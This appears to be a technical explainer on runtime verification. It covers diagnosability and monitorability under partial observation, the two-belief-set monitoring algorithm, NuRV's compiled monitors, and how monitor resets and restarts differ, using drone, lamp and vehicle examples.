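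S₄ differs from S₁ only in the delay, but this matters a lot in practice because a rotor in S₄ may have cracked at the first step even after any number of normal reports. The observer can learn that the drone is damaged but can never confirm that it is still intact. In S₁, an unbroken series of normal reports proves that no rotor had cracked up to two steps ago. Bollig proves that, in general, a single observer can detect every error within *D* steps exactly when it can also confirm, on an error-free run, that there was no error up to *D* steps ago.

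The equivalence fails when several monitors each see part of the system. Suppose a cracked rotor triggers a warning to either one of two on-board computers. Whenever a rotor cracks, one of the computers learns of it. But neither can confirm that the rotors are intact, because a warning may have gone to the other.

The delay in S₄ is unlimited because a fairness condition guarantees only that *r* eventually follows an error. Bollig notes that in finite-state models without fairness conditions, eventual detection always implies detection within some fixed number of steps. An engineer whose model gives only eventual detection should therefore examine its fairness conditions first.

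To check whether a system is diagnosable with delay *D*, an algorithm searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of traces that give the same observations up to some step *k* + *D*. One trace has an error at step *k*, and the other has no error up to step *k* + *D*. The algorithm can search by running two copies of the model side by side and allowing only steps on which their observations agree. S₂ has a counterexample for every *D*. S₄ does too, because the drone can keep reporting normal operation for *D* steps after the error.

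### Monitorability for a given system and observer

Diagnosability concerns one kind of event, whereas Bollig defines monitorability for arbitrary properties, relative to a system model and an observer. A property is monitorable if every observation sequence the system can produce has a finite extension, which the system can also produce, after which the observer knows whether the property is true. If the observer sees everything and the model allows every trace, this is the classical definition.

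Hidden variables can make a safety property unmonitorable. The property G¬*e*, "no rotor ever cracks", is monitorable when *e* is visible, but for S₂ its monitor outputs "?" for ever. A model of the system can more than make up for a hidden variable. In another of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while, then shows *r* for ever if a hidden error has occurred, or *s* for ever if no error ever occurs. The property is F*e*, "an error occurs at some time". A classical monitor that observes *e* can output "true" but never "false". With the model, a monitor that can't observe *e* can output "true" after *r* and "false" after *s*.

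Bollig's procedure for deciding monitorability uses three finite automata that read the same observations:

1. The first accepts the observation sequences that the system can produce.
2. The second accepts a sequence if the observer then knows that the property is true.
3. The third accepts a sequence if the observer then knows that the property is false.

The second and third automata are *knowledge monitors*. Each tracks all the states the model could be in, given the observations so far. The procedure runs the three automata in parallel, which gives a finite graph whose nodes are combinations of their states. It then tests whether every node that the system's observations can reach has a path to a node where the first automaton and at least one of the other two accept.

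For G¬*e* on S₄, the graph has two kinds of node. The verdict is "?" at nodes where the observer has seen only *p*, and "false" at nodes where it has seen *r*. Every "?" node has a path to a "false" node, so the property is monitorable. On S₂ the observer only ever sees *p*, so the verdict stays at "?" and the property is not monitorable.

Monitorability guarantees less than diagnosability. In a system that has all the traces of S₁ and S₂, some cracked rotors reduce power and others show no symptoms. G¬*e* is monitorable because a report of reduced power is possible after any series of normal reports, but the monitor misses every crack without symptoms. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) describes an extreme case. If the set of possible events includes one that the property forbids, the property is monitorable, since a monitor with three states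 can wait for that event. If the event never happens in practice, the monitor is useless. An engineer who leaves an impossible sensor code in the model may find that a property is monitorable for this reason alone.

### How hard these questions are

The known results apply to different settings, and most monitorability results assume full observation. In the table below, a Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that accepts an infinite trace if one of its runs on that trace visits marked states infinitely often. It is deterministic if each state and input allow at most one next state. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, and EXPSPACE contains those solvable with exponential memory. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

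| Question | Setting | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the observer learn of every error within *D* steps? | the system is a Büchi automaton, the error is hidden, and the input size counts *D* itself rather than its digits | polynomial time |
| Is it impossible for the observer ever to learn that a hidden event has occurred? | the system is a Büchi automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the property monitorable? | the property is a Büchi automaton, with full observation and no system model | PSPACE-complete |
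| Is the property monitorable? | the property is a deterministic Büchi automaton, with full observation and no system model | polynomial time |
| Is the property monitorable? | the property is an LTL formula with future operators only, with full observation and no system model | PSPACE-hard, and in EXPSPACE |
| Is the property monitorable? | the system is a Büchi automaton, some propositions are hidden, and the property is an LTL formula, possibly with knowledge operators | decidable |

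The first, second and last results are in Bollig's notes. The second question is about *opacity*, which designers want when the hidden event is a secret. It is harder than the first question, which is about diagnosability, because a single pair of traces can refute diagnosability, while refuting opacity requires finding observations after which every compatible trace contains the secret. To find them, an algorithm has to track whole sets of states. The knowledge monitors in the test for monitorability also track sets of states, which makes them exponentially larger than the model in the worst case.

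Sources disagree about how hard it is to decide monitorability for LTL formulas. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), which gives the polynomial result for deterministic automata, also reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL. Five years later, Diekert and colleagues could prove only the wider bounds in the table and described the gap as open, and Bollig repeated their bounds in 2026. An LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent Büchi automaton, so applying the PSPACE method to the automaton gives only an EXPSPACE bound for the formula. Diekert and colleagues also showed that a similar problem, testing whether every finite prefix can still be extended to satisfy an LTL formula, is EXPSPACE-complete, although some researchers had thought PSPACE was enough. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the wider bounds are safer to use.

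The polynomial bound for diagnosability depends on the number of states in the model, but a model with 40 Boolean variables can have about a trillion states.

### What to do when a property is not monitorable

When the test fails, the graph contains a node from which no verdict is reachable. The path to that node gives the designer a concrete observation sequence after which the monitor will output "?" forever. Repeating the test with every variable visible narrows down the cause. If the property becomes monitorable, the cause is a missing sensor. If it doesn't, some runs stay undecided even for an observer who sees everything, and the designer has to change the assumption or the property.

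For S₂, a vibration sensor that responds to cracked rotors would be enough. Cimatti and colleagues leave to future work the search for the smallest set of observable variables that makes a property monitorable. Ferrando and Malvone let the monitor use a limited resource to make more propositions visible while it runs. On their rover, telling cuts in a barrel from rust stains takes 2 units, telling the kinds of radiation apart takes 3, and only 3 units are available at a time. In one example, the monitor can prove a violation only if it checks radiation first and switches to cuts two steps later. It does so by luck, because the two options had the same estimated value and its rule for ties favours the larger group of propositions, which was radiation.

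Adding a sensor can even make a monitorable property unmonitorable. Suppose a patrol robot must return to its charging station infinitely often. In normal mode its movements are unrestricted. In test mode it may receive a shutdown signal at any time, after which it never visits the station again. If the monitor can't see the mode, the property is monitorable because, as far as the monitor can tell, a shutdown signal could still arrive and prove a violation. If the engineer adds a mode indicator and it shows normal mode, the monitor can never reach a verdict. This run could not have produced a verdict without the indicator either, but the monitor had no way to rule out test mode. The indicator therefore makes no verdict less definite.

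Strengthening the assumption requires no extra hardware, but it helps only if the stronger assumption is true. An engineer could turn S₂ into S₁ by assuming that a cracked rotor always leads to a report of reduced power two steps later. But if some cracks cause no symptoms, the monitor will treat a long series of normal reports as proof that the rotors are intact.

The remaining option is to change the property, for instance by adding a deadline, or to monitor only the part that the monitor can decide. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) does the latter automatically by replacing the property with two approximations, both monitorable for ordinary traces. The first is the smallest safety property that contains all the traces satisfying the original, and it has the same "false" verdicts. The second is the largest co-safety property that contains only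 traces satisfying the original, and it has the same "true" verdicts. If the first monitor outputs "true", this rules out a "false" verdict for the original property, and if the second outputs "false", this rules out a "true" verdict. Once both have happened, neither verdict is possible and the combined monitor stops.

For example, a robot may start with either a delivery, which it must eventually complete, or a patrol, during which it must keep returning to its station forever. The patrols make this property unmonitorable. If a designer rejected the property for that reason, deliveries would also go unmonitored, even though the monitor can output "true" for them as soon as the parcel arrives. The combined monitor of Ciccone and colleagues keeps running during a delivery and stops at the first step of a patrol.

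## Computing verdicts with two belief sets

The four verdicts are defined using L_K(μ), which is usually an infinite set of infinite traces, so a monitor can't check it trace by trace. Cimatti and colleagues instead compute two finite sets of states. One contains the states the system could be in now if its whole trace satisfies the property, and the other contains the states it could be in now if its whole trace violates the property. After each observation, the monitor updates both sets and checks whether either is empty.

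A single set could not distinguish the four verdicts. If a monitor kept only the first set, a non-empty set could mean "true" or "?", and an empty set could mean "false" or "out-of-model".

### Translating the property

In this example, a signal has a red lamp and a green lamp. The proposition *p* means "the red lamp is on" and *q* means "the green lamp is on". The property φ is *p* U *q*, "red stays on until green comes on", and the assumption K is that exactly one lamp is on at every step.

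The monitor needs φ in the same form as K, as a transition system. The translation starts from a law that splits "until" into a part about the current step and a part about the next one:

*p* U *q* ≡ *q* ∨ (*p* ∧ X(*p* U *q*))

It then replaces X(*p* U *q*) with a new Boolean variable *x*, so "*p* U *q* holds now" becomes *q* ∨ (*p* ∧ *x*), a formula about the current state alone. The value of *x* is a guess about the future. The resulting automaton, T_φ, has the same four parts as K, and a prime marks the value of a variable at the next step:

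- the variables are *p*, *q* and *x*,
- the initial condition Θ_φ is *q* ∨ (*p* ∧ *x*), so φ holds at step 0,
- the transition relation ρ_φ is *x* ↔ (*q*′ ∨ (*p*′ ∧ *x*′)), so each guess has to agree with the next state,
- the fairness condition is (*q* ∨ (*p* ∧ *x*)) → *q*, which must hold at infinitely many steps.

The fairness condition is needed to rule out the trace on which red stays on and *x* is true forever. Each guess on this trace is consistent with the next, so the other parts of T_φ would accept it even though green never comes on.

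Longer formulas need one such variable for each "next" and each "until". Past operators need variables too, but these record what has happened and involve no guessing. For O *self_test*, the variable *y* means "the drone passed its self-test at an earlier step". It starts false, and the rule *y*′ ↔ (*self_test* ∨ *y*) gives its next value.

The automaton for the negated property, T_¬φ, differs from T_φ only in its initial condition, which is ¬(*q* ∨ (*p* ∧ *x*)) in the example.

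### Combining it with the assumption

The next step is to run K and T_φ side by side. A joint state assigns a value to every variable of both systems, including the hidden ones. A joint trace must satisfy the initial conditions, transition relations and fairness conditions of both systems. The result, K ⊗ T_φ, has exactly the traces of K that satisfy φ, extended with values for the extra variables. Likewise, K ⊗ T_¬φ has the traces of K that violate φ.

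Some joint states have no fair infinite continuation, either because they have no successor or because every infinite continuation breaks a fairness condition. Before monitoring starts, the algorithm computes the set F of states from which at least one fair infinite trace continues. Cimatti and colleagues use a standard method by Emerson and Lei, which starts with all states and repeatedly discards those that can't reach every fairness condition again through the remaining states. The two automata have the same transitions and fairness conditions, so F is the same for both.

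If the engineer also knows that the green lamp has burnt out, K allows only red. The joint state with red on and *x* true can repeat for ever, but the fairness condition of T_φ then fails at every step, so F excludes this state. The first belief set is empty from the start, and the monitor outputs "false" before any observation arrives. If the algorithm had kept this state, the verdict would have stayed at "?" for ever. The early warning on the bottling line comes from the same computation, which excludes the traces on which the belt stops for ever.

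### The update rule

The *forward image* of a set of states *r*, written fwd(*r*), contains every joint state that can follow some state in *r* under both transition relations. With μᵢ as the observation at step *i*, the first belief set develops as follows:

1. Before any observation, *r*_φ = Θ_K ∧ Θ_φ ∧ F.
2. After the first observation, *r*_φ becomes *r*_φ ∧ μ₀.
3. After each later observation, *r*_φ becomes fwd(*r*_φ) ∧ μᵢ ∧ F.

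These formulas stand for sets of states, so "∧" means intersection. The second set, *r*_¬φ, is computed by the same rules, with Θ_¬φ in place of Θ_φ. The verdict depends only on which of these two sets are empty.

| *r*_φ | *r*_¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| not empty | not empty | inconclusive (?) |
| not empty | empty | true under the assumption |
| empty | not empty | false under the assumption |
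| empty | empty | out-of-model (×) |

In the lamp example, four joint states satisfy K, because either lamp may be on and *x* may be true or false. All four are in F. The following run starts with two observations of red and one of green. At step 3 both lamps are on, which breaks the assumption.

| Step | Observation | *r*_φ | *r*_¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before step 0 | none | red with *x* true; green with *x* true; green with *x* false | red with *x* false | ? |
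| 0 | *p* only | red with *x* true | red with *x* false | ? |
| 1 | *p* only | red with *x* true | red with *x* false | ? |
| 2 | *q* only | green with *x* true; green with *x* false | empty | true |
| 3 | *p* and *q* | empty | empty | out-of-model |

While red is on, the two sets differ only in the guess *x*, which is true in the first set (green will eventually come on) and false in the second (it never will). When green comes on at step 2, the second set becomes empty, because a state with red on and *x* false can be followed only by another such state. The property now holds whatever happens later, so *x* can take either value in the first set. At step 3 both lamps are on, but K allows no such successor, so the first set becomes empty too. Both sets then stay empty, because the forward image of an empty set is empty.

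The same rule handles missing readings. If nothing arrives at step 1, the observation is the formula "true", and intersecting with it removes no states. The first set then contains red with *x* true and both green states, while the second still contains red with *x* false. If the monitor observes green at step 2, the second set becomes empty and the verdict is "true". Under K, one of the two lamps must have been on at step 1, and the property holds either way. Without K, both lamps could have been off at step 1, which would violate the property, so the verdict would stay at "?" for ever.

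If the monitor observes red at step 2 instead, the state "red with *x* false" belongs to both sets. It is in the first because green may have come on unobserved at step 1, and in the second because red may have been on throughout. The monitor therefore can't compute the second set as the complement of the first.

### Why the verdicts are correct

Cimatti and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches the definition of the four verdicts. The main step is to prove the invariant that, after each observation, *r*_φ contains exactly the states that occur at the current step of some trace of K ⊗ T_φ compatible with all observations so far.

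The proof is by induction on the number of observations. For the first observation, the invariant follows from the initial condition and the definition of F. Suppose it holds up to some step. The forward image then contains every state that can come next. Intersecting it with the new observation removes the states that contradict the observation, and intersecting it with F removes those with no fair infinite future. Each remaining state has a compatible past and a fair infinite future, which together form a complete trace because the transition relation depends only on the current state. Conversely, the algorithm never removes the current state of a compatible trace, since that state satisfies the observation and is in F because the rest of the trace is a fair infinite future.

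The proof also requires T_φ to accept the right traces. In the example, *x* must be true exactly when *p* U *q* holds at the next step. If *x* is true, then at the next step either green is on, or red is on and *x* is true again. The fairness condition rules out repeating this forever without green, so green eventually comes on and red stays on until then. If *x* is false, then at the next step green is off, and either red is off or *x* is false again, so red never stays on until green comes on. The trace therefore determines every value of *x*.

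Therefore, *r*_φ is empty exactly when no trace in L_K(μ) satisfies φ, and *r*_¬φ is empty exactly when no trace in L_K(μ) violates φ. The four rows of the verdict table thus correspond to the four cases of the definition.

### What monitoring costs

The monitor stores its two current sets and discards the observations. The time each update takes depends on the sizes of K and φ but not on how long the system has been running.

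Monitors for other kinds of data may not run in constant memory. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, treat monitoring as solving a system of formulas that grows as observations arrive. In general, their monitor has to store more and more formulas. For some domains, including Boolean values and linear algebra, they found ways to keep memory constant by discarding formulas without losing any conclusions.

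The monitor's memory use is constant but can still be large. A system with *n* joint states has 2ⁿ possible belief sets, and *n* grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten Boolean variables give 1,024 joint states and more than 10³⁰⁰ belief sets. The monitor needs only two of these sets at a time, but even one can be too large to store as a list.

Cimatti and colleagues therefore store each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a graph that represents a Boolean formula as yes-or-no questions about its variables, with identical parts merged. If the variable order is fixed, each formula has exactly one reduced diagram, which makes it easy to test whether a set is empty or two sets are equal. With 40 variables, the set of all states in which *p* holds has about half a trillion members, but its diagram contains only one question. Other sets have no small diagram, and a poor variable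 order can make a manageable diagram enormous.

No representation can avoid the worst case, because monitoring under an assumption is in general at least as hard as model checking. Tian proves this and also shows that monitoring can be reduced to model checking, so the two problems are equally hard in general. For the reduction, one uses the finite sequence of observations to build a small system that counts the steps and forces each state to agree with its observation. Running this system alongside K leaves only the compatible traces. A model checker then checks whether all of them satisfy φ and whether all of them violate it. The verdict is "true" if only the first check succeeds, "false" if only the second does, and "?" if neither does. If both succeed, there are no compatible traces and the verdict is out-of-model.

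A model checker used in this way would make a poor monitor, because each new observation would require two new checks. The belief-set algorithm does the equivalent work once, before the system starts, when it computes F. If K is too complicated, this computation will often fail to finish, so the engineer will find out at the design stage. Even if it finishes, updates may be slow, because the diagrams for the belief sets can still grow during a run.

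### Compiling the monitor into a program

A small vehicle computer may have no room for a model checker's software and may need a guaranteed response time. The engineer can then compute all the belief sets in advance. The compiler starts from the initial pair of sets and applies every possible observation to it. Each new pair becomes a numbered location, and the compiler repeats the process from there until no new pairs appear. The process always ends because there are finitely many pairs, and the compiler can recognise a pair it has already found because the diagrams have a unique form.

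The result is a *Moore machine*, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. Bollig also models a monitor as a Moore machine. Tian's machine for the lamps has four locations, and the table gives the next location for each valid observation.

| Location | Verdict | Next if only red is on | Next if only green is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | ? | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | ? | 2 | 3 |
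| 3 | true | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | true | 4 | 3 |

Any other observation produces the out-of-model verdict. Locations 3 and 4 have different belief sets, so the compiler keeps them separate, although merging them would not change any verdict if there were no resets.

Compilation can greatly increase the monitor's size. For example, G(*alert* → X²⁰ *braking*) requires a car to brake exactly 20 steps after every alert. A monitor has to remember which of the last 20 steps had an alert, which gives more than a million combinations. The belief-set monitor can express each combination as a short formula over about 20 variables, but the compiled machine needs a separate location for each. Tian reports that generated programs sometimes approached a million lines of source code. Later versions of his tool store the transitions in tables and search them, which makes the programs much smaller and only slightly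 slower.

A compiler can also save space by leaving out transitions. Its most compact setting produces a monitor that stops at the first "true" or "false", which reduces the lamp machine to three locations. According to Tian, this version works fully as long as the assumption holds and nobody resets the monitor. But it can't report a violation of the assumption after a conclusive verdict, which is a serious gap if the assumption concerns a camera network that may fail later. The next setting keeps all transitions, and a third adds the locations needed for resets.

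Even the complete program differs from the belief-set algorithm after an out-of-model verdict. In the Prolog version in Tian's thesis, an observation that breaks the assumption produces this verdict but leaves the machine at its current location. If the next observation is valid, the program resumes giving ordinary verdicts. In the lamp example, it would output "true" again after the step with both lamps on, whereas both belief sets would stay empty in the algorithm. Tian writes that the programs in other languages have essentially the same structure. The software that receives the verdicts should therefore record the first out-of-model verdict permanently.

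The generated programs also accept a narrower range of observations. For *m* observable variables, there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ different Boolean formulas, which is over four billion for five variables. The compiler therefore allows only "true", "false" or "unknown" for each variable, which gives 3ᵐ possible inputs, or 243 for five variables. This covers missing readings but excludes relations between variables, such as the drone's scale reading that "exactly one of the two compartments is loaded". An engineer can still express this relation by adding an observable variable *one_parcel* and stating in K that it is true exactly when one compartment is loaded.

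### Speed and availability of NuRV

*NuRV* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) presents a tool that implements these methods as an extension of the model checker nuXmv. The engineer writes K in nuXmv's modelling language, SMV, and the property in LTL. The lamp example takes only a few lines. In the *NuRV 2.0.0 User Manual* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2022), its output for three steps of *p* followed by three of *q* is "unknown" three times, then "true" three times.

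The 2019 tool paper compares NuRV with a similar tool, RV-Monitor, on the same 55 LTL patterns that the researchers used to test assumptions. RV-Monitor receives one event per step, so they gave NuRV the assumption that no two of the six variables are true at the same time. Both tools ran on the same laptop.

| Measurement | NuRV | RV-Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors generated from 55 patterns | 55 | 37 |
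| Total generation time | 0.467 seconds, on one processor core | 78.619 seconds, on several cores |
| Time to process ten million random states, for each of the 37 shared patterns | about 250 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds to over 6 seconds |

NuRV took about 25 nanoseconds per state, nearly the same for every pattern. It reported a violation whenever RV-Monitor did.

The difference in the number of monitors matters less than it seems. RV-Monitor failed on eight long formulas and rejected ten others with the message that "violation" was not a supported state. Cimatti and colleagues describe these ten as safety properties, but they include G(*p* → F*s*), which no finite trace can violate. The eighteen missing patterns include all eight that needed an assumption in the earlier test before any conclusive verdict was possible.

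The running times also depend on resets. RV-Monitor stops reporting after the first violation, so the researchers reset both monitors after each one. RV-Monitor's time varied with the number of resets, so the slowest results partly measure reset time. More importantly for a vehicle with a camera network, both tools observed every variable, and the assumption was a single simple constraint. The test shows that compiled monitors run fast, but it does not show how long NuRV would take to build one from a detailed model with many hidden variables.

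NuRV has since gained a network server for monitors and, from version 2.0.0, export in a standard format for simulation components. These features are listed in *NuRV* (2023), a page by Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the Italian research institute that develops the tool. NuRV also offers monitors that call it as a library while they run, which avoids compiling every location in advance. Another of the institute's pages, *NURV*, lists the target languages for compiled monitors as C, C++, Java, Python, Common Lisp, Prolog and LLVM IR, a low-level language used by compilers. The tool also accepts assumptions with infinitely many states, which require a different algorithm based on solvers for numerical constraints. Academic use is free, and commercial users need a licence.

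The correctness proof covers the algorithm, but Tian states that the NuRV software is not formally verified. He formalised only part of the proof in a theorem prover. The developers compared compiled monitors with the belief-set version on many formulas and random traces, and an engineer can check an individual monitor with nuXmv. However, Fondazione Bruno Kessler reports that NuRV 1.9.1 fixed a serious bug in the algorithm for infinite-state systems that had produced wrong verdicts for certain rare properties.

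## Resetting and restarting a monitor

Once a car has left its lane, the monitor for G *in_lane* reports "false" permanently, so its output can't show whether the car drifts out again. To detect another departure, the operator needs the monitor to evaluate the property from a later step.

Restarting the monitor achieves this but erases its history. Tian uses the bottling line to show why this is a problem. If two bottles miss an ingredient, the second fault may happen before anyone has dealt with the first, and a restart may then discard the observations that are evidence of the second. A reset instead keeps the observations and moves the starting point of the property.

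### What a reset changes

A resettable monitor receives an on/off signal with each observation. Let *m* be the latest step at which the signal was on, or 0 if it has never been on. Cimatti and colleagues keep the definition of the four verdicts, except that the monitor judges φ at step *m* of each trace instead of at step 0. The set L_K(μ) still contains only the traces of K that fit all the observations since step 0, and past operators in φ can still refer to steps before *m*. A restart discards the earlier observations, treats the next observation as step 0 of a new trace, and applies the initial condition of K to it. NuRV supports both operations, calling a reset a "soft" reset and a restart a "hard" reset.

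After a reset, the monitor evaluates the property starting with the observation that arrives with the reset signal. If the operator resets the monitor while the car is still outside its lane, the verdict is immediately "false" again, so the signal should come with the first observation of the car back in its lane. The starting point can only move forward. Tian notes that a monitor that has evaluated a property from step 5 can't then evaluate it from step 3.

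A reset keeps past observations but drops unmet obligations. In the earlier run of the delivery drone, a customer requested a parcel at step 6, when the drone was empty, and the monitor for G(*p* → F*s*) output "false". If the hatch stays closed at step 7, no new request arrives, and the operator resets the monitor, the verdict becomes "?", because the property now covers only requests from step 7 onwards. The monitor still records the drone as empty, so it will output "false" as soon as another customer makes a request. After a restart, it would treat the drone as full and output "?" for that request.

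If the customer from step 6 should still count, the engineer can add a condition to the property:

(¬*s* S (*p* ∧ ¬*s*)) → F*s*

Under this condition, if a request is still waiting for a release, a release must follow. The original property already implies this at step 0, so adding the condition changes nothing before the first reset. At step 7, the added condition makes the verdict "false" again.

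### The reset step

The belief-set algorithm needs only one additional rule. When observation μᵢ arrives with the signal on, the monitor

1. unites its two belief sets, *r* = *r*_φ ∨ *r*_¬φ,
2. computes the forward image fwd(*r*), which contains the states that can come next,
3. splits the result into a new *r*_φ = fwd(*r*) ∧ χ(φ) ∧ μᵢ ∧ F and a new *r*_¬φ = fwd(*r*) ∧ χ(¬φ) ∧ μᵢ ∧ F.

Here χ(φ) is the formula for "φ holds now" in terms of the current joint state. For the lamp property *p* U *q*, it is *q* ∨ (*p* ∧ *x*), where *x* is the guess about the future.

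Cimatti and colleagues call the union in the first line their paper's most important discovery. Every trace that fits the observations either satisfies or violates φ from the previous starting point, so its current state is in one of the two sets. Conversely, every state in either set is the current state of some trace that fits. The union therefore contains exactly the states the system could be in now, and it no longer depends on whether φ held from the previous starting point.

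A monitor needs both *r*_φ and *r*_¬φ to restart correctly. After a "false" verdict, *r*_φ is empty, so a monitor that continued from it alone would have no states left. After two red lamps, *r*_φ contains only the state in which green will eventually come on, and *r*_¬φ contains only the state in which it never will. A monitor that kept just one of these sets would still rely on an unjustified prediction after the reset.

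The third line uses χ(φ) rather than the full initial condition Θ_φ, which also sets every variable for a past operator to false. This is correct only at step 0, when nothing has happened yet. For example, suppose a drone has passed its self-test, and the variable *y* records this. Then *y* is true in every state in the union, so intersecting the union with "*y* is false" would leave both belief sets empty. The monitor would output "out-of-model" even though the drone had done nothing wrong. The reset step also omits the initial condition of K, because it describes the system at step 0 and not its present state.

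Tian's compiled monitor for Y*p* ∨ *q* ("red was on one step ago, or green is on now") shows how the past affects a reset. If red is on for two steps in a row and the monitor is reset at the second, the verdict is "true". Restarting it at that step instead gives "false", because the new trace has no previous step. The compiled monitor therefore needs two locations to jump to on a reset, and the last lamp it observed determines which one it uses.

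The argument about the union extends the correctness proof to resets, but the 2019 version contains a small error. It describes *r*_φ as a set of states on traces of K ⊗ T_φ, where every trace satisfies φ from step 0. After a reset, however, φ may hold from the new starting point even though it failed earlier. Tian's thesis corrects this by changing the automaton in the proof so that it no longer requires φ to hold at step 0. The algorithm stays the same.

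### An event that can happen only once

Cimatti and colleagues illustrate resets with the property G¬*p* under the assumption that *p* occurs at most once. For a drone with a single emergency parachute, *p* can mean "the parachute fires". K expresses the assumption with a variable *d*, "the parachute fired at an earlier step", which starts false and becomes true at the step after *p*. In K, *p* cannot occur when *d* is true. The automaton for the property adds a guess *x*, "the parachute will fire at a later step".

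In the following run, the signal arrives at step 2. The belief sets come from the monitor with the reset, and the last column gives the verdicts of a monitor that restarts at step 2 instead.

| Step | Observation | *r*_φ | *r*_¬φ | Verdict with reset | Verdict with restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¬*p* | *d* false, *x* false | *d* false, *x* true | ? | ? |
| 1 | *p* | empty | *d* false, *x* false | false | false |
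| 2 (signal) | ¬*p* | *d* true, *x* false | empty | true | ? |
| 3 | *p* | empty | empty | out-of-model | false |

At step 2 the union contains a single state, in which the parachute is firing. In the only possible next state, *d* is true and the parachute can't fire again. This state satisfies χ(G¬*p*), which is ¬*p* ∧ ¬*x*, so it goes into the new *r*_φ and the verdict is "true". The violation before the reset therefore lets the monitor rule out any further violations.

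The difference at step 3 matters more to an operator. The restarted monitor reports what looks like an ordinary violation, whereas the reset monitor reports that a single parachute can't have fired twice, so either the assumption or a reading is wrong.

If the signal had arrived at step 1, along with the observation of the parachute firing, the verdict would still have been "false" at that step and would have stayed "false" at step 2.

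### Resetting at every step

If the signal is on at every step, *m* is always the current step, and each verdict is about whether φ holds at that step. When φ has only past operators, this is the same as evaluating it in past-time LTL, a logic that many monitoring tools use. One example in Tian's thesis is *closed* ∧ Y*open* ("the gate is closed now and was open one step ago"), which detects the moment a gate closes.

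| Step | Gate | Verdict without resets | Verdict with a reset at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | false | false |
| 1 | closed | false | true |
| 2 | closed | false | false |
| 3 | open | false | false |
| 4 | closed | false | true |

Without resets, the monitor evaluates the formula only at step 0. Since step 0 has no previous step, the monitor always outputs "false". Its verdict can change from "true" to "false" and back without contradiction if it is reset, because each verdict then applies to a different step.

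Tian proves that when the monitor observes every variable, these verdicts are always conclusive and match the finite-trace semantics of past-time LTL. He checked the proof in a theorem prover. A monitor that always resets can be smaller than one that must accept a reset at any time. For the gate formula, the first compiles to five locations and the second to eleven.

Cimatti and colleagues describe the result as the first automata-based algorithm for past-time LTL. Earlier tools rewrote the formula after each observation or kept a table of its parts' current values. Such a table is enough for a fully observed system, so resets help more when variables are hidden and the monitor needs an assumption. For example, in the drone design S₁, a hidden rotor crack leads to a report of reduced power two steps later. A monitor for O*e* ("a rotor has cracked by now") that resets at every step outputs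 "?" while the reports are normal, because a crack in the last two steps would not show yet. A monitor for YYO*e* ("a rotor had cracked by two steps ago") outputs "false" after every normal report and "true" when the report of reduced power arrives. Tian points out that fault-diagnosis systems define their alarms with formulas of this kind, which a monitor has to evaluate at the current step.

Some versions of past-time LTL treat the first step as its own predecessor, so Y*open* is true at step 0 if the gate is open then. In NuRV, Y*open* is always false at step 0. Tian conjectured that changing the initial values of the past variables would be enough to support the first convention, but he had not implemented this.

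### Why a reset can't clear an out-of-model verdict

Cimatti and colleagues wrote of the lamp example in 2019 that the out-of-model verdict remains "unless the monitor were reset", and Tian repeated this in his thesis. By their definition, however, a reset has no effect on this verdict, and only a restart can clear it. Whether L_K(μ) is empty depends on all the observations and not on *m*. In the algorithm, the union of two empty sets is empty, and so is its forward image. The 2019 paper's diagram for the "at most once" example also shows out-of-model as a state that the monitor never leaves.

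NuRV's generated programs differ on this point. According to the manual by Cimatti and colleagues, the version in the modelling language SMV reserves location 0 for out-of-model, and a reset from location 0 leads back to location 0, which matches the definition. The Prolog version departs from it by staying at its old location and then resuming ordinary verdicts.

Staying at the old location also makes the program fall one step behind. Suppose K requires the red and green lamps to alternate, and the monitor observes red, then both lamps at once because of a faulty reading, then red. Red is correct under K at the third step, but the program treats this observation as if it came directly after the first red, where K requires green, and reports a second error.

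The operator's next step depends on the cause. If the latest reading was wrong, the monitor can return to the belief sets from before that step, treat the reading as missing, and continue. This requires a saved copy of those sets, and it can fail if an earlier reading was also wrong, because the sets may no longer contain the system's actual state. A more cautious method is to discard all the observations and restart from every state that K allows at any time. Neither method helps if K itself is false, because every later verdict would rest on an assumption that the system has already broken. The engineer can prepare for this by running a second monitor with a weaker assumption from the beginning. Its verdicts are less definite, but it may still give them when the first monitor cannot. Until the operator finds the cause, the vehicle may have to rely on a fallback controller.

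### Starting a monitor in mid-run

A restart applies the initial condition of K to a system that may no longer be in its initial state. For example, suppose a drone alternates between its left and right cameras, starting with the left. K describes this with a variable *right*, which starts false and flips at every step. If the monitor can observe *right* and restarts at step 1, the initial condition requires *right* to be false, but the monitor observes that it is true. The verdict is then out-of-model, even though the drone is behaving as K requires.

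The error is harder to notice if *right* is hidden. In the following run, the monitor observes only whether the active camera reports an obstacle. The property is G¬(*right* ∧ *obstacle*), "the right camera never reports an obstacle". No obstacle appears at step 0, and the signal arrives at step 1.

| Step | Active camera | Obstacle reported | Restart from the initial state of K | Start from all reachable states | Reset |
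|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (signal) | right | no | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | left | yes | false | ? | ? |
| 3 | right | yes | false | false | false |

The restarted monitor wrongly treats step 1 as the left camera's turn, so it attributes the obstacle at step 2 to the right camera and outputs "false", even though nothing has violated the property at that point.

The sound way to start a monitor in mid-run is to replace the initial condition with the set of all reachable states. A program can compute this set by starting from the initial states and adding forward images until no new states appear. It should compute the set for K and the property's automaton together, so that the variables for past operators are also limited to values they could have by then. If the system follows K, its actual state is in this set, and the verdicts "true" and "false" are correct. In the table, this monitor cannot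 determine at step 2 which camera is active. By step 3, two consecutive steps have produced an obstacle report, and one of the reports must have come from the right camera.

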